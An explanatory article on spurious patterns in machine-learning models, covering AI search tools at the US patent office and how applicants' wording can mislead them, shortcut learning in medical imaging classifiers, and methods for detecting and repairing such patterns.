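The data could also contribute, because the team obtained the outcomes in February 2021 and left out pending applications, so the sample for the latest years contains more cases that ended quickly. Accuracy over time isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Examining which words lost their predictive value, and whether examiners had begun to cite different legal grounds, would help.

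### When applicants choose the words

Patent offices mainly use machine learning to search for prior art. A search tool compares the text of an application with earlier documents and ranks the most similar ones first. Similar wording usually means that two documents describe similar things, but it can mislead because applicants choose the wording, and some benefit if the examiner misses an earlier invention.

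Suppose a simple tool ranks earlier patents by how many terms they share with an application. One earlier patent uses "mug", "handle", "lid" and "sensor". An applicant describes the same object as a "beverage-retainer" with a "grip", a "closure" and a "sensor", so only "sensor" matches. A patent for a water pipe with a "valve", a "closure" and a "sensor" shares two terms, so it ranks above the mug patent. Modern tools can learn that a closure may be a lid, but they have more trouble with a word the applicant has just invented.

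Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, studied this problem with observational data and an experiment on patent search. When applications left out information, possibly on purpose, the machine-learning tool was biased towards documents whose wording resembled the claims. Users needed expertise in the technical field to find the most relevant prior art. Skills specific to a particular generation of technology also mattered.

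Route Fifty's *Algorithms can be gamed, but experienced humans can help* lists some of the tactics the researchers had in mind. Applicants can omit relevant citations, add irrelevant information, coin hyphenated words or give existing words new meanings. According to the article, the researchers considered it "practically impossible" to train an algorithm to recognise incomplete or inconsistent applications on its own.

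If a patent office used BERT to screen claims, lawyers could learn to write "wherein" more often and adjust the punctuation without changing the invention. The metal token on an X-ray was a more stable clue because nobody gained anything from its position.

### AI tools at the US patent office

The USPTO has introduced several AI tools since 2022. The table is based mainly on *AI Use at the USPTO*, an overview by the law firm OBWB.

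| Tool | Introduced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SimSearch | September 2022 | Ranks prior art by similarity to an application's text |
| DesignVision | July 2025 | Finds images similar to those in a design application |
| Automated search pilot | October 2025 | Sent applicants a list of prior art before examination began |
| Class ACT | March 2026 | Assigns classification codes to trademark applications |
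| Scout | In stages from 2025 | Summarises applications and answers questions, using a choice of large language models |

SimSearch doesn't consider drawings, so it can miss a machine that is easy to draw but hard to describe. The search pilot remained small, and the office accepted only 76 of 169 requests to take part. It began in October 2025, and Mondaq's *USPTO Launches AI-Assisted Automated Search Tool* gives April 2026 as the latest planned end date.

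Scout is the most general of these tools. An official quoted by MeriTalk said it had 2,000 to 3,000 users during a gradual introduction. The office has loaded its examination manual into Scout so that new patent examiners can ask about procedure without asking a supervisor. All trademark work units, including the attorneys who examine applications, gained access in July 2026, according to USPTO's *Head of the class*. OBWB reports that Scout can also check whether an application meets the rules on clear and complete description, but that patent examiners did not yet have this function.

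None of these tools determines whether an invention is novel. OBWB says they are limited to searching and to work before examination, though it expects the office to extend them to novelty and obviousness. In a June 2025 presentation, the USPTO listed help with drafting official letters to applicants among the ideas it was exploring. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* reports that the office has since asked vendors for tools to assist with examination and quality review.

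The main pressure comes from the workload. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published a review of the backlog of unexamined applications. According to the headline of Brachmann (2026), in *GAO Report*, the patent office's targets for reducing the backlog are unsustainable if staff remain under strain and keep leaving. A month earlier, Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year, as Graham (2026) reported in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*.

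### Is patent search a safer use of AI?

In *Machine Learning at the Patent Office*, Rai (2019) argues that a fairly small extra investment in searching for prior art during the first examination could be a cost-effective way to make patent decisions more accurate. She considers machine learning a promising use of that money. She adds that machine learning in patent examination does not raise the same strong concerns about individual rights and discrimination as it does in other government and court decisions, although even search poses challenges.

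This is convincing for a tool that only suggests documents, because an examiner can open a suggested patent and see whether it discloses the mug's sensor. A recruiter has nothing comparable to check a score for "fit" against. The tool also compares inventions rather than people.

The argument is weaker for a model that predicts grants. The phrases that BERT could exploit are conventions of professional drafting, so a model that relies on them might give higher scores to applicants who can afford experienced lawyers. Suzgun and colleagues advise anyone using their data to consider its potential biases, especially in work that uses information about inventors or examiners. A text-based search tool could plausibly work less well for people who describe their inventions in unusual terms, though no one has shown that the USPTO's search tools disadvantage particular groups.

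Search can also fail by leaving out a relevant document. This is hard to notice because an examiner can reject an irrelevant suggestion but can't inspect a document that isn't listed. Slepian objects in a 2025 conference paper that search tools based on neural networks can't be explained. An explanation of the ranking would help more with the documents near the top than with a missing one.

### No known case of a wrong decision

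Nobody appears to have traced a grant or refusal to a spurious pattern in a patent office's AI tool. The classifiers that read only the claims are research models, and the USPTO is not known to use anything like them to decide applications. Its examiners remain responsible for those decisions.

The closest thing to a report of harm comes from the firm OBWB, which describes an apparent surge in obviousness rejections that combine five or more earlier documents. The firm suggests that some examiners may be relying too heavily on SimSearch's ranked list, but it calls this anecdotal. Examiners under time pressure could also produce such rejections without AI, so a comparison of rejections from before and after September 2022 would have to account for time pressure.

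A wrongly granted patent might go unnoticed for years, until a competitor challenged it with a document that the examiner had missed. The search record, unlike the document itself, could show whether the software had ranked the document too low or the examiner had overlooked it. For design patents, the office already sends applicants the details of the examiner's DesignVision query and its results, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI Innovation*.

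## Finding and removing a pattern nobody suspected

Researchers found most of the patterns described so far because somebody suspected them. Knappich and colleagues, for example, knew to delete the reference numerals from patent claims, but BERT still used other clues that nobody has identified. Several methods can now search for a spurious pattern without a guess at what it is, but each requires some prior knowledge, which limits what it can find.

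| Way of searching | What researchers must know | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hide part of the image | Where the disease can appear | A misleading feature inside that area |
| Edit the image | Which feature to add, and how to add it realistically | Features that the editor can't change separately |
| Audit the data before training | Facts recorded about each example | Anything nobody recorded |
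| Examine the network's activations | Labels for each concept they want to check | Concepts that are not on the list |

### Diagnosing lung disease with the lungs hidden

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, hid the part of each image that doctors need and checked whether networks could still make the diagnosis. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with the lungs outlined by software. They made five versions of every X-ray. One was complete, one showed only the lungs, and one showed everything except the lungs. The last two did the same with a rectangle around the lungs, because the outline reveals the shape of the lungs even when they are hidden. The team trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version to detect five conditions, then tested them on all five versions.

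Networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle hidden had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. The team also built simple models that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. Their AUCs ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks did better on all five conditions, so the rest of the image was more informative than those three facts.

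A network trained on X-rays with the lungs hidden has to use the rest of the image, so this result doesn't show what a network uses when it is trained on complete X-rays. The networks that were trained on complete X-rays did better on all five conditions when tested with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, their AUCs for three conditions were close to 0.5 or below it.

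Some of this can be explained without spurious patterns. Fluid collects around the lungs and the heart lies between them, so hiding the lungs along their outline can leave real signs of disease visible. Lungs on a blank background also look unlike ordinary training images, and a network might fail for that reason alone. But when the team gradually enlarged the hidden area, the largest drop in performance for most conditions came only after most of the image was hidden. The AUC for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 until the entire image was hidden.

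The team also showed 75 of the images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images with hidden lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident identified two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The resident also struggled with some complete X-rays, so this small test can't measure the networks' advantage precisely, but it suggests that the networks were using something doctors don't look for.

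### The right region but perhaps the wrong feature

The same method found nothing obviously wrong in a second task, detecting glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The table shows the AUC of networks trained and tested on the same version of the photographs.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
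|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks did best with the disc in view and were close to guessing without it, as they should. However, the disc contains more than one feature. Doctors compare its width with that of the cup, a hollow at its centre. A disc 1.5 mm wide with a 0.75 mm cup has the same ratio as a disc 2 mm wide with a 1 mm cup. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

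To test whether size mattered, Sourget and colleagues resized the masks in one class of photographs at a time. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images, the AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. They conclude that the network may be relying on the size of the disc instead of the ratio. Enlarging the area also exposed a strip of retina that was absent from this network's training images, so the network may have responded to the strip.

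The network trained with the disc hidden provides cleaner evidence, because enlarging the mask adds nothing new to the image. Its AUC also rose, up to a point, as the mask on the glaucoma images grew. Disc size therefore seems to predict the label in this collection, though neither test proves that a network trained on complete photographs relies on it.

The team used SHAP, an explanation method that covers parts of an image and measures how the output changes. SHAP highlighted the disc, but it would do so whether the network measured the ratio or only the disc's size. If the network relies on size, it could perform worse in populations whose discs are typically larger or smaller. SHAP also highlighted the edges of the photograph, where the three cameras used for the collection leave different traces, such as printed text.

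### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

Editing an image can separate features that lie in the same place. DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. *RoentMod* presents a tool that makes such edits from a written instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass". The tool combines a chest X-ray generator with a general image-editing method, which adds noise to the original X-ray, then removes it step by step while steering the result towards the instruction. Starting from the real image preserves much of the patient's anatomy.

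A radiologist and a radiology resident assessed 800 edited X-rays made from 100 originals with no findings. About 93% looked realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of the edits. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the tool added them less reliably.

The team then added one disease at a time to healthy X-rays and recorded how four existing models' scores for other diseases changed. They converted each score to a percentile, its rank among the model's scores for a whole collection of X-rays. If a model recognises a hernia by its appearance, adding a lung mass should barely change the hernia percentile.

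All four models reacted to diseases they were not meant to detect. Ark+, a foundation model for chest X-rays, reacted least overall, but a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, another foundation model, unrelated diseases raised the scores for pneumonia and oedema by 58 to 75 points. This is probably because sick patients often have several problems at once, so a model trained to predict many diseases can lower its loss by learning a general sign of illness and using it for all of them.

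The editor's unrequested changes complicate this interpretation. Edits meant to add oedema also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases, and hearts looked enlarged in 35% to 50% of the edits for the other diseases. A higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct. Enlarged hearts can't explain why a lung mass raises the score for a hernia, but invisible traces of editing might. Running healthy X-rays through the editor with an instruction to keep them healthy could show whether editing alone raises the scores.

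### Auditing the data before training

Masking and editing both need a trained network. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a tool called G-AUDIT to look for risky patterns in the data before a network is trained. The team comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026) reported that the work had appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

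G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, two scores. Utility measures how much an attribute *A* reveals about the label *Y*. It is based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *Y*:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. In the portable X-ray example, knowing which machine took the image reduces this to 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is 0.71 bits. The tool also corrects for agreement that would arise by chance.

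An attribute is dangerous only if a network can detect it in the input. To measure this, the team trains a separate network to predict the attribute from the image, then calculates the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. A network might predict a patient's age from the cancer itself, so for tasks like this one the team trains one predictor on malignant cases and another on benign ones.

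The table shows results for ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion photographs, where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
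| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The greatest risks were the year and the original size of the image, which probably reveal the camera or the clinic. The networks could recognise the original size even though the team had resized every photograph to the same size. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed these risks.

In a balanced collection, a two-valued clue that was right 63% of the time would have a mutual information with the label of about 0.05, the same as this utility. To find out how much harm such a clue could do, Drenkow and colleagues planted an obvious mark with the same utility in the training images. They compared the trained network's AUC on images where the mark kept its usual relationship with the diagnosis and on images where that relationship was completely reversed. The two AUCs differed by about 0.2. This is close to a worst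 case, since real clues are harder to see than the planted mark and seldom reverse completely.

The tool also works on text and tables. One task was to judge whether doctors' wording stigmatised patients in 5,201 passages from medical records. For two of the three kinds of wording, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. Specialty can be a proxy for both, because all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records, some of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading.

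ICT Health describes a case in which one clinic treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, while another saw far fewer cancers and used a different camera. One of the clinics also regularly placed rulers in its photographs. If nobody had recorded the rulers, G-AUDIT could not rank them, but it could still flag the clinic if the records listed which clinic each image came from. An earlier version of the method, described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified nearly imperceptible marks, but researchers still need a label for each mark they want to assess.

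Scoring attributes one at a time can also miss those that predict the diagnosis only in combination. Suppose one clinic uses camera A for its cancers and camera B for everything else, while an equally large clinic does the reverse. If half the images from each clinic show cancer, neither the clinic nor the camera predicts the diagnosis alone, so both have a utility of zero. Together they predict it perfectly, as the two inputs do in the XOR problem.

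A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is spurious. Age, for example, has a real connection with skin cancer, so a person with medical knowledge has to decide which high-scoring attributes are spurious. An audit of the data also can't show which of the available clues a network will use.

### Stored in the network but not used

A probe can often detect a concept in a network's activations even when the concept has no effect on the output. One reason is that early layers keep much of the information in the image. If a photograph shows a ruler, the first layers will respond to its edges, but later layers may discard that information.

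A probe can also succeed when the layer contains no separate information about the concept. Suppose a layer stores only one number, which perfectly indicates whether an image shows melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Half of the images used for the check show melanoma, and a microscope lens frames the picture in 80% of the melanoma images and 5% of the others. A probe that predicts a lens whenever the melanoma score is high will be right 87.5% of the time. Its accuracy comes from a correlation in the images used for the check, and the network may never have learned anything about lenses.

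*ICON decomposition* deals with this by considering all the labelled concepts together, along with the diagnosis. It first looks for combinations of activations that vary closely with combinations of concepts. Within each combination, the concept with the largest weight gets credit for all the variation it can explain, and each further concept gets credit only for what it adds. Suppose the diagnosis alone explains 40% of the variation in a layer, the lens alone explains 20%, and both together explain 41%. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, it gets 40%, the lens gets 1%, and 59% remains unexplained. For any layer,

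$$\sum_k \text{share of concept } k + \text{unexplained share} = 1$$

where the diagnosis counts as one of the concepts.

To test the method, the team trained ten networks with a lens effect added to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. Across these networks, the lens's share of the importance given to all concepts at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. The lens also appeared in the early layers of the network trained without it, because the images used for the check contained it. That network had filtered the lens out by four layers before the output, whereas a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images kept it to the end.

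The team then checked the clean network on images in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. In the last two layers, the ICON score for the lens stayed below 1% at every level of correlation. The score from an ordinary probe rose with the correlation, up to 12%, although none of the network's training images contained a lens.

Giving shared variation to the strongest concept reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a real shortcut by crediting its effect to the diagnosis. If every melanoma image and no other image contained a lens, the method could not separate the lens from melanoma. In the test that detected the shortcut, only 10% of the melanoma images had a lens, which made the two easy to distinguish. A developer who checks a network on images with the same bias as its training data may get a less reliable answer.

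The team also applied ICON to networks that read brain scans. One was meant to identify binge drinkers among middle-aged and older people, and it was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex, while a probe also pointed to several health measures. When the team trained a new network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The balanced dataset was smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

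A second network estimated people's age with an average error of 2.9 years. A probe ranked employment status and sex highly, but employment depends on age, so a probe could predict it from the age estimate. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in the output to age and less than 1% to the other 30 concepts combined. Two independent checks found no evidence that the network relied on employment status, sex or household income beyond their link with age, although one could not cover employment status.

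The remaining 22% of the variation in the age estimate was unexplained. It might come from a shortcut missing from the list, or from a concept that the network stores in a way this linear method can't detect. ICON can therefore indicate that there may be a pattern nobody suspected, but it can't identify the pattern.

### Alarms that always go off

Using several detectors is not necessarily safer than using one, because some may raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo et al., 2026) compared 13 methods that look for traces of attributes such as sex in a network's activations. On artificial data with no such trace, three of the methods raised an alarm every time.

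The team could run 12 of the methods on the artificial data, and requiring at least seven to agree eliminated the false alarms. But four of the 12 could not raise an alarm there because they needed information that the artificial data lacked, so the rule in effect required seven of the remaining eight to agree. When the team planted a weak trace, only five methods raised an alarm, probably including the three that always do. A rule this strict can therefore miss a weak pattern.

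On real chest X-rays from Stanford, six to eight of the 13 methods detected the patient's sex in each of the seven networks tested. Without the three unreliable methods, this fell to three to five out of ten. Cajas and colleagues also found identical patterns of alarms for age and race within every network, which they attribute to yes-or-no thresholds that hide real differences. Many of these methods, like probes, detect information in the activations whether or not the network uses it.

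### How far direct inspection has come

ICON can't read everything a network computes. Researchers must first list the concepts to look for, and even then ICON describes the network's inner layers only roughly. *ICON decomposition* measured this on artificial pictures, where researchers could change each concept directly and see how much a layer's activations changed. Errors were scored from 0, for an exact match with the concepts' true shares, to 1, for complete disagreement. In the last two layers before the output, ICON's average errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods at each layer.

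ICON's accuracy levelled off at about 250 labelled images. In the last layer before the output, the next-best method needed about 5,000 to match it. This matters in medicine, where researchers often have labels for only a few hundred patients. Because ICON only observes the activations, the team recommends confirming its findings with separate tests, such as trying the network on unfamiliar data.

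### Repairs and the shortage of counterexamples

Most repairs for a known spurious pattern depend on counterexamples, which are cases where the pattern points to the wrong answer. The table compares what several repairs require.

| Repair | What developers need | If the training data has no counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight or discard examples | A label for the pattern on each example | It can't work |
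| Retrain the last layer | A small balanced set | It can work if the set comes from elsewhere and the core features have survived |
| Add edited images | A realistic editor and correct labels | It can work because the editor creates them |
| Follow a specialist network | A small set without the pattern | It can work if the set really is free of the pattern |

Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, half of them from sick patients, and a marker predicts the diagnosis 99.9% of the time. Only ten images are counterexamples, five from each class. A developer who discarded images to balance the four combinations of marker and diagnosis would keep only 20. Reweighting keeps every image but makes each counterexample count 999 times as much as an ordinary image, and a large network can memorise the ten counterexamples.

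Some methods don't need labels. Just Train Twice, as Boland and colleagues describe it, uses a network's errors to identify examples that probably contradict the pattern, then gives those examples more weight. Knappich and colleagues similarly used BERT's mistakes to build a test. The approach finds nothing useful if the first network has memorised the exceptions or if there are none. It can also give extra weight to images that are merely mislabelled.

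Randomly covering parts of the training images needs no labels either, and it stops a network from depending on any single area. Boland and colleagues point out that this is risky in medicine, where the only sign of disease may be small enough to be covered completely. Random covering also doesn't target the spurious pattern specifically.

### Training on edited images

The RoentMod team used its editor to create the missing examples, then trained a network on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH archive and 136,000 artificial ones, most with one added disease. The table compares the new network's AUC with that of an existing network trained only on real images from the same archive. PadChest is the external test.

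| Finding | NIH, existing → new | PadChest, existing → new |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | 0.784 → 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

The gains on PadChest, the Spanish dataset, were mostly small except for hernia, and the score for lung mass fell slightly. The existing network was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edited images. To isolate it, the team would need to train the new network again without those images. Ark+, which was trained on much more real data, still did better than the new network on five of the six findings.

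When the team repeated its earlier test, the new network had mostly stopped reacting to unrelated diseases. This result is weaker evidence than the results on real X-rays, because the network had trained on images made by the same editor as the test images.

The repair also introduced a new spurious pattern. The team had asked the editor for only one disease per image, so the network learned that one disease makes others less likely and tended to give a second disease a low score. The team suggests adding several diseases to some images, or recalibrating the network during training.

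In a related repair, counterfactual knowledge distillation, an image generator alters a picture until the network changes its answer. A person or another model then judges whether the disease itself has changed. If only a marker has changed, the network trains on the altered picture with its original label. Nobody has to identify the marker beforehand, but the generator must be able to alter it without altering the disease, and the judge must be able to recognise the disease.

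### Following a specialist

Boland and colleagues use a different kind of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They train a "specialist teacher" on a small, carefully chosen set of images without the misleading pattern. They then train a second network, the student, on the full collection, which includes images with the pattern. Probes on several of the student's layers predict the diagnosis, and the loss penalises the student when these predictions differ from the teacher's at the matching depth.

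The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the teacher gives to answer *i* and $q_i$ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives a collapsed lung a probability of 60% from the features in an early layer. If the student gives it 65%, the penalty is about 0.005. If the student has detected a scanner's noise and gives it 99%, the penalty is about 1.2. The method therefore discourages a student from becoming certain too early, as networks that use a simple shortcut tend to do.

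The student's training images don't have to be labeled for the pattern or include counterexamples. The X-ray experiment with planted marks had no counterexamples, and guiding the intermediate layers still helped. The team also tested the method on images of skin lesions and artificial brain scans, and reports that in many cases the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data.

The teacher needs to be trained on the task. Teachers trained only on everyday photographs gave worse results than those trained further on the medical images. The teacher doesn't have to be large, which is useful because a large one would easily overfit a small set of images. Even AlexNet could guide a ResNet18.

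Choosing that set is difficult. Boland and colleagues select it by hand, and in their experiments they knew which marks they had planted. A hospital that doesn't suspect its scanner could choose a small set in which the scanner still predicts the diagnosis, and the student would then learn the shortcut from the teacher. Karvonen and Marks's edits to language models similarly needed texts that differed in a trait someone had already named. Collecting the small set from patients who all went through the same scanner, whatever their diagnosis, would remove that clue even if nobody suspected it.
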